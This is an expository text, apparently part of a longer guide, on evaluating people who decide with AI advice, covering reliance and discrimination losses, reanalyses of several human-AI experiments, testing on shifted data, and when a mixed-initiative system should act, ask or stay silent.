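A reliance loss suggests that people have the wrong general impression of the AI, so the designer could show them how accurate it has been on past cases. A discrimination loss calls for help with individual cases, such as a label on unusual ones and the AI's record on each kind of case. If people could already tell the cases apart but didn't make the effort, better incentives or a required pause before accepting advice might help more.

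The 2024 paper acknowledges that the two losses are not independent. Extra reliance would gain 3.2 points for someone who already knew when to follow the AI, but the person in the example doesn't. Of the 28 pieces of advice they rejected, 16 were right and 12 were wrong, so accepting eight more at random would raise their accuracy by only about 0.6 points. Learning to recognise unusual cases would gain the full 4.8 points without changing how often they followed the AI, so the designer should start there.

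### Estimating the benchmark from limited data

The example assumes that the evaluator knows the AI's true record in each kind of case. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate this record from the experiment itself, and a small experiment can easily make the benchmark too high.

Suppose the AI and the person are equally likely to be right in every disagreement, so nobody could do better than 50%. If an evaluator sorts the disagreements into pairs and picks whichever source did better in each pair, the apparent accuracy will be 75%, because half the time one source is right in both cases by luck. With groups of ten the apparent accuracy is 62%, and with groups of 100 it is 54%. The excess over 50% is overfitting, because it comes from chance patterns in the data that nobody could have known.

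When every case is a different piece of text, each one can become its own group. The benchmark then equals the score from always picking the right answer when either source had it, which is 90% in the 200-case example. Reliance loss rises from 3.2 points to 4, and discrimination loss from 4.8 to 8. This overfitting can make people look much worse at recognising good advice than they are.

Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman treat that result as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they use an algorithm to group similar cases, work out the best choice for each group on part of the data, and check it on the rest. They choose a number of groups that raises the score without creating a large gap between the scores on the two parts. Grouping discards some information, so the true benchmark should be at least this high. They also repeat the calculation on many random resamples to show how much the results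 vary by chance.

This check has a weakness when many participants judge the same cases. A random split puts answers about the same case in both parts, so the calculation can use the AI's error on a case in one part to predict the same error in the other. Evaluators can avoid this by keeping all the answers about a case in the same part.

### Three experiments reanalysed

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked online workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Their model classified 87% of the reviews correctly. Some participants saw only highlighted words, others saw the model's answer, and others saw both its answer and a statement of its accuracy. People did better the more the AI influenced them, which Lai and Tan described as a trade-off between performance and human control.

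In data from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), people alone scored 51.1%, and those who saw the answer with the accuracy statement scored 74.6%. Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman's reanalysis compares this improvement with the baseline and finds that always following the model would have beaten every group. It would even have beaten perfect choices made at the groups' own reliance levels. The benchmark was only slightly above the baseline, so people could add almost nothing, and the experiment was a poor test of complementary performance.

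The reanalysis also found that the accuracy statement led to less discrimination loss than highlighted words did, with a similar reliance loss. It suggests this was because people learned from the statement how the model's answers related to the truth. That explanation is doubtful because the same figure appeared with every review. Lai and Tan had also found that people followed the model more when they saw an accuracy statement, even when the stated accuracy was low.

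Bansal and colleagues wanted to avoid tasks where the AI was much more accurate than people. One of their tasks used 20 multiple-choice questions from a preparation book for the American law school admission test. The AI got 65% right, and people working alone had scored 67% in a pilot. Each group had about 100 people, who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence when answering the questions. Most groups also saw some form of explanation.

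Every group with AI help did better than either the people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve performance further. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was correct.

In the reanalysis, people followed the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and all the groups remained far below the benchmark. Telling participants to trust the AI less would therefore have achieved little. They needed explanations that showed when the AI was likely to be wrong.

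The size of that discrimination loss is less certain. Everyone answered the same 20 questions, so the data show which ones the AI got wrong, but participants did not have that information when they answered. The check with grouped cases supported the original result, but it split the data at random. A test on new questions would show how much of the loss people could have avoided.

*The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021) describes the third experiment, in which online workers predicted whether offenders in Pennsylvania would be arrested again within three years. Participants gave both a probability and a yes-or-no answer. One group saw a risk tool's estimate from the start, and the other made a prediction first and then revised it.

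Participants often predicted a re-arrest even when they put its probability well below 50%. After seeing the tool's estimate, they moved their probabilities toward it but rarely changed their yes-or-no answers. Fogliato and colleagues found nearly identical performance whether participants made their own prediction first or saw the estimate from the start. They found no sign of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. If anything, people who predicted first ended up closer to the tool's estimate.

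The reanalysis scored probabilities and yes-or-no answers with the same formula, one minus the squared distance from the outcome (1 for a re-arrest, 0 for none), and concluded that people were better at giving probabilities than at deciding. However, this formula favours probabilities. Someone who correctly puts the chance of re-arrest at 40% can expect to score 0.76 by saying 40% but only 0.60 by saying no. A more useful finding is that people with the tool scored higher than people alone on probabilities but about the same on yes-or-no answers. An evaluator who collected only one type of answer could have reached the wrong conclusion about whether the tool helped.

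The reanalysis also casts doubt on the finding that the two groups did equally well. Their final scores were similar, but the baseline was slightly higher for the group that saw the estimate immediately, so the people who predicted first did better relative to what was possible. In the main text, the people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. In the appendix, which repeats the analysis with grouped cases, the other group had the lower reliance loss. Until someone resolves this contradiction, the result is not a good reason to make people predict first.

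### Information that people and models leave unused

Discrimination loss shows that people could have made better use of what they had, but not which information they missed. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, propose a measure for this, called agent-complementary information value. An "agent" here can be a person, a model or the two together. The measure is

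value of V = R(D, V) − R(D),

where D is the agent's decisions, V is some further information, and R is the best expected score anyone could achieve with the information in brackets. If a physician has already used a patient's temperature, it will have influenced the physician's decisions, and adding it to them will improve the score very little. If adding the temperature improves the score a lot, the physician has probably left it unused. Amin and colleagues' marginal value starts from everything a person knows, whereas this measure needs only a record of what the person decided.

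In the 200-case example, the best possible score using the person's initial decisions alone is 70%, assuming that errors fall evenly on the two possible answers. Adding the AI's advice raises it by 10 points to 80%, and also knowing which cases are unusual raises it by another six to 86%. The person's final decisions score 78%, eight points below the best possible score with all this information. This gap equals the two losses combined.

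Guo and colleagues tested the measure with 421 people who estimated the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa. Participants saw six features of each house, but the researchers disguised two of them, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y". One AI model used all six features and the other only the four that people could understand. Adding noise to the first model's data made the two about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. Compared with the best possible use of people's own guesses, the six-feature model could in theory reduce errors by 4.6 percentage points and the four-feature model by only 2.0.

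Participants estimated each of 12 prices first alone and then with one of the models. Some also saw a standard explanation called SHAP, which shows how much each fact raised or lowered the model's prediction. Others saw SHAP with highlights on the facts that gave the model information people tended to miss. The table shows how far the average error fell, in percentage points.

| Explanation | Six-feature model | Four-feature model |
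|---|---|---|
| None | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| SHAP | 5.88 | 6.22 |
| SHAP with highlights | 6.94 | 5.31 |

The results don't really support Guo and colleagues' conclusion that the model with more complementary information helped people more. Averaged over all explanations, its lead was only 0.28 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.555). Without the highlights, the four-feature model was slightly ahead. The evidence for the highlights is better, because they produced a statistically significant improvement with the six-feature model. But people who saw them with the four-feature model improved less than those who saw no explanation. The significance tests also counted each person's 12 estimates as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

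Existing data on four other tasks give similar results. The AI's advice had the most complementary information on a task about art, where people also improved most. It had the least on a task about cities, but people improved more on that task than on one using census data. People may not achieve the improvement that the measure shows is possible.

Guo and colleagues compared five models with radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays, using blood tests for heart problems as the ground truth. Each model added information that the reports lacked, amounting to at least 20% of all the available information, and the reports added information to every model. VisionTransformer added the most at every trade-off between misses and false alarms that they tested, so a hospital could prefer it without agreeing on how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. The analysis probably underestimated what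 the radiologists knew, because it reduced each report to positive, negative or uncertain.

In a dataset of 5,524 people's judgments about deepfakes (videos altered or generated by AI), the AI model's predictions contained about 65% of the available information. People's own answers contained 15%, and their answers after seeing the predictions contained only 30%. One clue people had missed was a flickering face, and seeing the AI's prediction only slightly improved their use of it. Guo and colleagues suspect that participants followed the AI without looking at the video more carefully.

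The same approach can show whether an explanation is worth testing. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves that an explanation calculated only from the case and the model's prediction can't help an ideal decision-maker who already has both. Such an explanation can help real people only by making that information easier to use. Before recruiting anyone, researchers can therefore calculate how much an ideal decision-maker who sees the case would gain over someone who makes the same decision in every case. In an example about whether to take a biopsy, the gain was about 25%, which left room for an explanation to help.

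### Decisions without a settled problem

All these calculations need a list of possible actions and outcomes, a value for each result and some way to learn the right answer. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (October 2026) argue that many real decisions lack these things, and that researchers distort such decisions to make them measurable.

In a hypothetical case, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm approaching. An AI system correctly says that the left path is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and injures their head. A measure of reliance would record that the hiker accepted correct advice. But the hiker might have done better to wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask someone with more experience, and the AI never mentioned those options.

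Decision theorists call a problem a small world if people can list everything that might happen and what would follow. They may not know the probabilities, but they could learn them with more information. In a large world, people can't make a complete list and may not be sure what they want. Benk and Sokol point out that Leonard Savage, whose work underlies this kind of decision theory, thought it "ridiculous" to apply it to large worlds.

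They distinguish three levels at which AI could help. At the lowest level, a person chooses between known options. At the middle level, the person decides how to choose, perhaps by following a rule, taking small steps or delegating to an adviser. At the highest level, the person works out the goals and the options. Trust calibration deals only with whether to delegate to the AI. It also assumes a fixed standard for good advice, although talking to an AI can change what people want.

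Benk and Sokol say that the 2024 framework works well only because it assumes that someone has already settled what the decision problem is. Hullman and colleagues hold that without a defined decision problem, researchers can describe what people do but cannot call their decisions bad. Benk and Sokol also object to this position because they think it excludes the decisions that matter most.

Hullman and colleagues had already answered part of this criticism. They claim only that a researcher who finds fault with a decision needs a standard to compare it with, not that people reason like the ideal decision-maker. Stating the payoffs lets readers object to assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden. Participants left to guess the payoffs may also choose goals quite unlike their goals in real life.

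Hullman and colleagues also discuss critics' worry about value collapse, where a single score can crowd out people's other values. They reply that vague instructions don't bring those values into an experiment. Researchers can first study what people care about, then use the answers to set the payoffs in a later experiment. If people disagree only about the payoffs, an evaluator can also test many payoffs, as in the X-ray comparison.

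This reply is strongest for decisions that people make often and can eventually check, such as whether a scan shows a blood clot. Physicians may disagree about how harmful a false alarm is, but they know what a clot is and what they can do about it. Refusing to state a payoff in such a case would only make the evaluation harder to criticise.

It is much weaker for the hiker. Taking the shorter path might count as a mistake if an evaluator added "wait" to the options and "injury" to the outcomes, but those additions are easy to think of after the accident. Testing many payoffs would not have helped either, because changing the payoffs cannot add an option that nobody listed. The same problem arises when a frail patient considers an operation that might prolong life but end their independence. The patient may work out which matters more only while discussing the operation, and will never learn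 what would have happened under the other choice.

A small-world problem, such as predicting re-arrest, can be only one part of a decision. Fogliato and colleagues found that judges' sentences depended on the gravity of the crime as well as the risk of re-arrest. An evaluator could therefore measure reliance loss on the risk predictions precisely and still not know whether the tool led to better sentences.

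Benk and Sokol would judge such decisions by the process, asking whether the person considered the right goals and chose a sensible way to decide. They admit that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's decision a success. Their criticism is a good reason to conclude less from a reliance score, but they don't yet offer evaluators another measure to use.

Before a study, evaluators can check whether the problem is settled enough for the framework to apply by asking several people who make the decision to write down the options, the possible outcomes and what would show that a choice was right. If the lists match and people differ only in how much they value each outcome, the framework applies, and evaluators can report results for a range of payoffs. If people list different options or goals, evaluators should begin with a descriptive study of how they make the decision.

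## Testing on familiar and unfamiliar data

Suppose a hospital has to choose between two AI systems, A and B. On familiar (in-distribution) cases, A is right 90% of the time and B 86%. On shifted (out-of-distribution) cases, A is right 60% of the time and B 74%. If s is the share of the hospital's cases that are shifted, overall accuracy is 0.90 − 0.30s for A and 0.86 − 0.12s for B. A is more accurate until s reaches 0.04/0.18, or about 22%, and B is more accurate above that.

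Developers often test a model on a random sample of the data they collected. That sample contains no shifted cases, so A would do better on it even if A were the wrong choice for the hospital. The hospital needs to know how many shifted cases to expect and how its physicians respond when the AI gets worse, because their response can change the 22% considerably.

### Kinds of shift

The table gives examples for an AI system that looks for lung clots. The last example applies only if the system also reads the physician's notes.

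| What changes | Example | Who is likely to know about it |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Cancer patients whose scans were not meant to find clots | Physicians who order the scans |
| Equipment | A scanner that produces noisier images | Technicians |
| Rare cases | Patients with unusual blood vessels | Senior radiologists |
| Definitions | The hospital stops treating the smallest clots | Whoever writes the treatment guidelines |
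| Wording | A new form on which physicians describe symptoms | Staff who fill in the form |

Equipment can cause a shift in the data even without a new machine. *Understanding Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the Electrophysiologist* warns that algorithms trained on a narrow range of heart signals may fail when noise, filtering or electrode position varies in routine ways.

A changed definition is the easiest kind of change to overlook, because the cases can stay the same. Textbooks call it concept shift, and D2L's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives changing diagnostic criteria for mental illness as an example. Suppose the AI flags 100 scans, of which 80 show a clot, and 20 of those clots are tiny. If the hospital stops treating tiny clots, only 60 of the flags are still useful, although neither the scans nor the AI has changed.

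A case that is unfamiliar to the AI may be routine for the person. A radiologist who reads cancer scans all day has seen many blood clots found by accident, but images from a noisy new scanner may confuse both the radiologist and the AI. Evaluators should therefore measure how well people and the AI each perform alone on cases that differ from the AI's training data.

### Building a shifted test set

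Machine-learning researchers usually start from data that someone has already collected. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) contrasts this with safety engineering, in which people first specify the data they need. They then often collect an initial set, study how it varies and revise the specification.

People who know the work should help write that specification. An evaluator can ask them what will be different next year and which cases make them slow down. Their answers should be specific enough that two people could sort cases by them and agree. "Chest scans ordered to see how far a cancer has spread, in patients with no symptoms of a clot" is specific enough, but "difficult patients" is too vague.

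The best unfamiliar cases are real ones from another hospital, another machine or a later period. *Artificial intelligence in mental health care* recommends testing on patients from other times and places before any live use. If there are too few real cases, the evaluator can construct some, for instance by adding noise to existing scans. Experts then have to check that the recorded answer is still right, because enough noise will make a clot impossible to see. Constructed cases can also mislead. For example, a Reddit moderation model did worse on artificial political comments than on real ones.

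Next, the evaluator should check that the new cases differ from the familiar ones, for example by training a simple program to tell them apart. If the program does no better than chance, the change may be too slight to test anything. If it succeeds, the evaluator should find out how, because it may only be reading a date printed in the corner of each image. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* explored more specialised detectors with models for skin cancer, lung sounds and Parkinson's disease, and the models made unreasonable predictions on shifted data. These checks won't reveal a change in how the correct answer is defined. To measure that, experts have to relabel some old cases under the new definition and count how many answers change.

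It is tempting to pick the cases on which the AI fails, but they make it look worse on shifted data than it is.

Finally, the evaluator has to estimate how common the shifted cases will be. If 30 of 200 randomly chosen recent cases fit the description, the estimate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 20%. The estimate also depends on what the evaluator counts. The share of clots that physicians find by accident can differ greatly from the share of scans on which they might find one by accident. Suppose a hospital finds 150 clots on 1,000 scans for suspected clots, and another 30 by accident on 1,000 cancer scans. The cancer scans are half of everything the AI reads, but they contain 17% of the clots it could miss and make up 53% of the clot-free scans on which it could raise a false alarm.

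Rare shifts need extra cases, just as rare errors do, and the evaluator should then weight the results back to the expected mix.

### Models trained on much of the internet

Such testing is harder with a language model trained on much of the public internet. Its developer seldom publishes a list of the training data, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a case is new to it. Even for much simpler models, the difference between familiar and unfamiliar cases can be a matter of degree and hard to quantify, as Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) point out in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*.

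Some evaluators use cases that date from after the model was trained, or private records that were never online. This guards against memorised answers, but new cases can still closely resemble old ones, as last week's pneumonia cases resemble last year's. A model may also handle a rare disease badly even when thousands of web pages describe it.

Under a more practical definition, a case is shifted if it differs in a way the evaluator can name from the cases already used to test the product. Evaluators who use this definition make no claim about what the model saw during training, but they can tell a buyer whether the existing test results will apply to the new cases.

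Rewording test questions is a partial check for memorised answers. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) tested 60 language models on 1,171 questions from 30 exams, then retested the best models on systematically transformed versions, and their scores fell. A model that has learned the subject should answer equally well when the changes preserve a question's substance. However, a drop in scores can't show whether the model had memorised the original questions or is just sensitive to wording.

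### Consistent answers to reworded questions

Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) therefore separates sampling stability, how much a model's choices vary when researchers repeat a prompt, from perturbation stability, how much they vary when researchers change irrelevant details. An evaluator needs both measures because, if a model changes its answer in 10% of identical repeats, a 10% change after rewording is no evidence that the wording had an effect.

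In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of consistency on tasks that most people find easy. They arranged 544 prompts in families of four closely related questions. In one prompt, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models each answered between 96% and 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and the variants within a family, their average score fell to 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%.

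Much of that drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will give four right answers in a row 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the variants were harder for the models. Even so, a user who asks such a model 20 of these questions a day will get at least one wrong answer on 46% of days.

The difference was very large among weaker models. The weakest model got at least one answer right in nearly every family but was consistently right in only 19% of them. Someone who tried it once on each kind of task could easily trust it far too much.

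The test can't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong. Of the wrong answers, 73% concerned visual perception. A hospital that uses AI to summarise letters should write its own families of questions and have staff confirm that each variant has the intended answer.

Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy. In examples from *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B gave highly consistent wrong answers to some variants of a mathematics problem, and answered another problem correctly but became less consistent when the wording changed. A physician who asks the AI the same question twice and gets the same answer learns little about whether that answer is right.

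### Younger defendants and shorter biographies

None of those tests included people who had to act on the answers. Liu and colleagues ran one of the first experiments to compare people and AI on both familiar and shifted cases. They suspected that earlier experiments had made complementary performance look harder to achieve than it is, because splitting the data at random tests the AI under its best conditions.

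They used three tasks. In the first, participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release. In the second, participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third, participants read a short online biography and judged whether the person was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

The researchers created a shift by leaving part of the data out of training. The release model learned only from defendants aged 25 or over, the reoffending model from those aged 26 or over, and the profession model from biographies of at least 281 characters. Younger defendants and shorter biographies served as the shifted cases. Each task had 1,296 participants, all online workers, who each judged ten familiar cases and ten shifted ones. The table compares the AI with people working without it.

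| Task | People, familiar | AI, familiar | People, shifted | AI, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking terms of release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, people with AI help did worse than the AI alone in all three tasks. On shifted cases, they still did worse at identifying professions, but roughly matched the AI at predicting what defendants would do. The gap was generally smaller on shifted cases, but people with AI help never beat the AI alone by a statistically significant margin.

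In the table, the gap also shrank for people who had no AI, mostly because the AI got worse, so the smaller gap is not evidence of better teamwork. In the release task, four of the six groups scored slightly above the AI on shifted cases, and one of those four had no AI help.

Liu and colleagues also found that participants agreed with the AI less often about younger defendants, particularly when it was wrong, and suggested that people may be better at recognising its mistakes on shifted cases. But in the release task, the answers of participants who never saw the AI's predictions showed the same pattern, and these participants can't have been reacting to its advice. The experiment did not record initial decisions before the advice, so we can't tell whether participants who saw it recognised the AI's mistakes or would have answered differently from the AI anyway. With biographies, agreement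 was slightly higher on shifted cases, perhaps because the short texts gave people too little information.

The split also limits what the experiment can show. The researchers chose the ages and lengths that produced the largest drop in the AI's accuracy, so the size of the drop does not predict how much accuracy would fall in a court. Younger defendants were also harder for people to judge. The models were simple linear ones from 2021, and the participants were not judges.

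### Explanations people could experiment with

In the same experiment, Liu and colleagues tested whether people would use the AI better if they could interact with it. Some participants saw static explanations, with colours showing which details had raised or lowered the AI's prediction. Others could change a defendant's age or criminal record, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction changed.

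The interactive version did not improve decisions in any task, on familiar or shifted cases, and did not make people less likely to agree with wrong predictions. It made them more likely to call the AI's help useful in both tasks about defendants. Its users also took longer, with a median of about 12 minutes compared with 7 for the other participants.

Participants who had used the interactive explanations were more likely to name age and offence type as important in the release task, and race and sex in the reoffending task. They were less likely to name prior convictions, one of the best predictors of breaking the terms of release. Liu and colleagues worry that the explanations reinforced biases people already had. The evidence is exploratory because it comes from a survey at the end of the study. In a pilot study, some participants barely used the controls, and one said they knew how the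 tool worked but not what they should do with it.

### Whether people adjust to a shift

People don't always rely less on AI in unfamiliar cases. According to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), Chiang and Yin found in *You'd Better Stop!* that people relied on the AI more on shifted cases, although it performed worse there. One possible reason is that people also feel less sure of themselves in these cases, and so rely on whatever advice they have.

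*Warnings and Endorsements* describes a related mistake. If an AI slightly overestimates the price of ordinary houses and greatly overestimates the price of mansions, which were missing from its training data, its users should make a small correction for ordinary houses and a large one for mansions. In an online experiment, participants who saw both familiar and unfamiliar cases made corrections that were too similar. Their answers were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those of participants who saw only one type.

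A warning on unfamiliar cases reduced this distance by 35%, a note endorsing the AI on familiar ones reduced it by 28%, and both together reduced it by 49%. These simple labels worked even for cases just outside the range of the training data. But whoever labels the cases has to know that range, which is easy for the size of a house and much harder for a letter that a language model has to interpret.

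In an online fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. This saves time if the confidence is justified. But if the AI sounds just as sure on shifted cases, people will put less effort into the predictions that most need checking. People in the experiment also generally gave the AI's predictions too little weight, so telling them to be more sceptical of every prediction could easily do harm.

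Experience in one area may not help in another. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) worked out the best weighting of human and AI predictions on some topics, then applied it to a topic left out of the calculation. The weighting carried over well to some topics. On others it did worse, and the relationship between human and AI predictions changed in ways that were hard to anticipate. A team that has learned how much to trust the AI on one kind of question should test that level of trust again before applying it to another kind.

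### Nurses with good and bad predictions

An evaluator can never anticipate every shift. Joint Activity Testing partly addresses this problem by choosing cases on which the AI does well, moderately and badly, and measuring how people perform with it at each level. It doesn't matter why the AI does badly, so evaluators can learn something from the results about shifts that nobody has foreseen.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a study in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They worked either without AI or with AI that provided a predicted chance that the patient would need emergency attention, notes highlighting relevant data, or both. Good performance meant high concern for the emergencies and low concern for the others.

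Participants were 53% to 67% better at separating emergencies from other patients with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A loss of 100% means they no longer separated the two groups at all, and a larger loss means they were more worried about the patients who were not emergencies. Adding highlights of relevant data to the predictions made no significant difference, and highlights without a prediction had a similar but weaker effect than predictions.

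The AI struggled with some cases that participants handled easily without it. Its misleading predictions led people to misjudge cases they would otherwise have got right, even though people and the AI could in principle have covered each other's weaknesses. The researchers' later analysis suggested that participants couldn't reliably tell when the AI was wrong.

These figures also show why an average is a poor summary. If every case were at one extreme or the other, the AI would improve average performance as long as the share of cases with misleading predictions stayed below a threshold of about 31% to 41%, depending on which ends of the two ranges we use. A hospital where 10% of cases had misleading predictions would report a clear average gain, even though its nurses failed to recognise emergencies in that 10%.

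Nearly all the study's participants were students, and they rated only ten written cases, which is not the same as watching a patient through a night shift. The method's developers also have an interest in promoting it, although they admit that it is slow and expensive. Still, the loss is large enough to take seriously, and a hospital could repeat the test with its own nurses and a few cases that its AI gets badly wrong.

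### A and B with experts and novices

We can now add users to the comparison of A and B. Suppose experts catch half of all errors, except for A's errors on shifted cases, where they catch only a fifth because A's advice sounds confident. Novices catch a tenth of all errors. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that people who catch an error replace it with the right answer, and that nobody rejects correct advice.

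On shifted cases, A is wrong 40% of the time. Experts catch a fifth of those errors, which raises accuracy from 60% to 68%. B is wrong 26% of the time, and experts catch half of those errors, which raises accuracy from 74% to 87%.

| Who decides | A, familiar | A, shifted | B, familiar | B, shifted | B is better above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90% | 60% | 86% | 74% | 22% shifted |
| Experts with AI | 95% | 68% | 93% | 87% | 10% shifted |
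| Novices with AI | 91% | 64% | 87.4% | 76.6% | 22% shifted |

For novices, B still becomes better at 22%. They catch the same share of every kind of error, which reduces A's and B's errors by the same proportion, so the same system still has fewer. Experts who caught half of every kind of error would therefore also do better with B from 22%. The fall to 10% for experts comes entirely from A's confident mistakes on shifted cases.

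The one-fifth catch rate is therefore the most important number to measure well. If experts caught none of those mistakes, B would be better above 7%. If the evaluator had seen experts respond to only 40 of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be between about 8% and 32%, which would put the switching point between 8% and 12%. A's developer could also improve the system without making it more accurate. If A flagged its answers on shifted cases as uncertain and experts then caught half of its mistakes there, A would remain the better choice up to 22%.

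Suppose the hospital expects 15% of its cases to be shifted. On accuracy alone, A is better, at 85.5% to B's 84.2%. Novices also do better with A (87.0% to 85.8%), but experts do better with B (92.1% to 91.0%), so the hospital could reasonably buy different systems for different departments.

It might do even better by using A for familiar cases and B for shifted ones. With perfect sorting, experts would score 93.8%. If a tenth of familiar cases went to B and a fifth of shifted cases went to A, they would still score about 93.1%. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* makes a similar point about systems in which people choose which cases to give the AI. If they give it only familiar ones, its accuracy on those matters most. The risk with sorting is that nobody notices a new kind of case and it goes to A by default.

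### When errors on shifted cases cost more

So far, every error has counted the same, but an error on a shifted case may be worse than one on a familiar case. If the AI misses a clot that a physician already suspects, someone is likely to keep looking for it, but if the scan was done for cancer, perhaps nobody will look again. Suppose the people affected compare these errors by the method used earlier for misses and false alarms, and say that an error on a shifted case is w times as bad as one on a familiar case.

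With experts, A makes 2 fewer errors than B per 100 familiar cases and 19 more per 100 shifted ones. B is therefore better when

19ws > 2(1 − s).

With novices, the corresponding numbers are 3.6 and 12.6. The table shows how large the share of shifted cases must be before the hospital should prefer B.

| Cost of an error on a shifted case (w) | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Same as on a familiar case | 9.5% | 22.2% |
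| 3 times as much | 3.4% | 8.7% |
| 5 times as much | 2.1% | 5.4% |

If 15% of cases are shifted and w is 3, the hospital should choose B for both novices and experts. But some physicians might say that w should be below 1 because clots found by accident are less dangerous, since the patients have no symptoms. If w were 0.5, B would be better for experts only if more than 17% of cases were shifted, so at 15% the hospital should choose A.

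### Reporting the results

The hospital should report results separately for each group of users and each type of data, because a single figure such as "91% accurate with AI" leaves out nearly everything in this comparison. With any overall figure, it should also state the proportion of each user group and data type included.

| | Familiar | Shifted | Overall, with 15% shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
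| Experts with A | 95% | 68% | 91.0% |
| Experts with B | 93% | 87% | 92.1% |
| Novices with A | 91% | 64% | 87.0% |
| Novices with B | 87.4% | 76.6% | 85.8% |

The lowest score is for novices using A on shifted cases. They are right on only 64% of them, nearly 13 percentage points fewer than with B, although A looks slightly better for novices overall. A real report should also include results for people working without AI and separate the kinds of shift, because a new scanner and a new group of patients may cause different errors. The same table should include measures of reliance, such as how often people switch to wrong advice, because these may also vary with the kind of shift.

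When the data is divided into many groups, one group can score well below the others even if the AI is equally accurate on all of them. Suppose the AI's true accuracy is 80% on each of ten groups of 50 cases. The lowest of the ten scores will average about 71% by chance. The evaluator should report the number of cases and a confidence interval for each group, and retest the lowest-scoring group on new cases before concluding that the AI is less accurate there. A score of 68% from 100 cases has a margin of error of about 9 points, so even a large gap may need more data to confirm.

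Reports also need to name the exact version of the AI, because an update can change the errors the AI makes. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care* notes that two sets of clinical trial guidelines, SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, emphasise the AI's version, human-AI interaction and shifts in the data.

The mix of cases will change too. A hospital that chose A for its novices because 15% of cases were shifted could review another 200 random cases every few months, and reconsider if the shifted share approached 22%. Another hospital can use the same table without repeating the study if its staff and shifted cases are similar. If 30% of its cases are shifted, novices would score 82.9% with A and 84.2% with B, so it should choose B for them.

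## Evaluating systems in which person and AI can both take the initiative

Systems A and B gave advice on every case, whether or not anyone needed it. A mixed-initiative system also has to determine when to act. An early example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then filled in a calendar appointment, asked whether to do so, or did nothing.

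### Act, ask or stay silent

Horvitz (1999) argued in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* that a mixed-initiative system should choose the option with the highest expected utility for the user. Suppose the utilities are as follows.

| | User wants the action | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | −1 |
| Ask first | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 |

If p is the chance that the user wants the action, the expected payoff is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, for acting and 0.6p − 0.2(1 − p), or 0.8p − 0.2, for asking. The system should therefore stay silent when p is below 0.25, ask when p is between 0.25 and 0.67, and act when p is above 0.67.

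Now suppose the user is concentrating on other work, so that a question has a payoff of only 0.5 if they want the action and −0.5 if they don't. The expected payoff of asking is then p − 0.5, which is half that of acting. Acting is better than asking when p is above 0.5, and silence is better than both when p is below 0.5, so there is no range in which asking is best.

Expertise also changes the payoffs. An expert may spot an unwanted action at once and undo it, so its payoff is −0.3 instead of −1. A novice may not notice it until it has caused real trouble, so its payoff is −4. The table shows what the system should do for each user, with the other payoffs as in the first table.

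| User | Stay silent | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who undoes mistakes at once | p below 0.23 | Never | p above 0.23 |
| Novice who overlooks mistakes | p below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.90 | p above 0.90 |
| The same novice, who answers a quarter of questions wrongly | p below 0.75 | 0.75 to 0.82 | p above 0.82 |

The last row assumes that a user who mistakenly answers "no" is interrupted and also loses the service, and that a mistaken "yes" leads to the unwanted action. Novices have the most to gain from a question, but only if they can answer it. When they can't, the system should usually stay silent or ask someone else.

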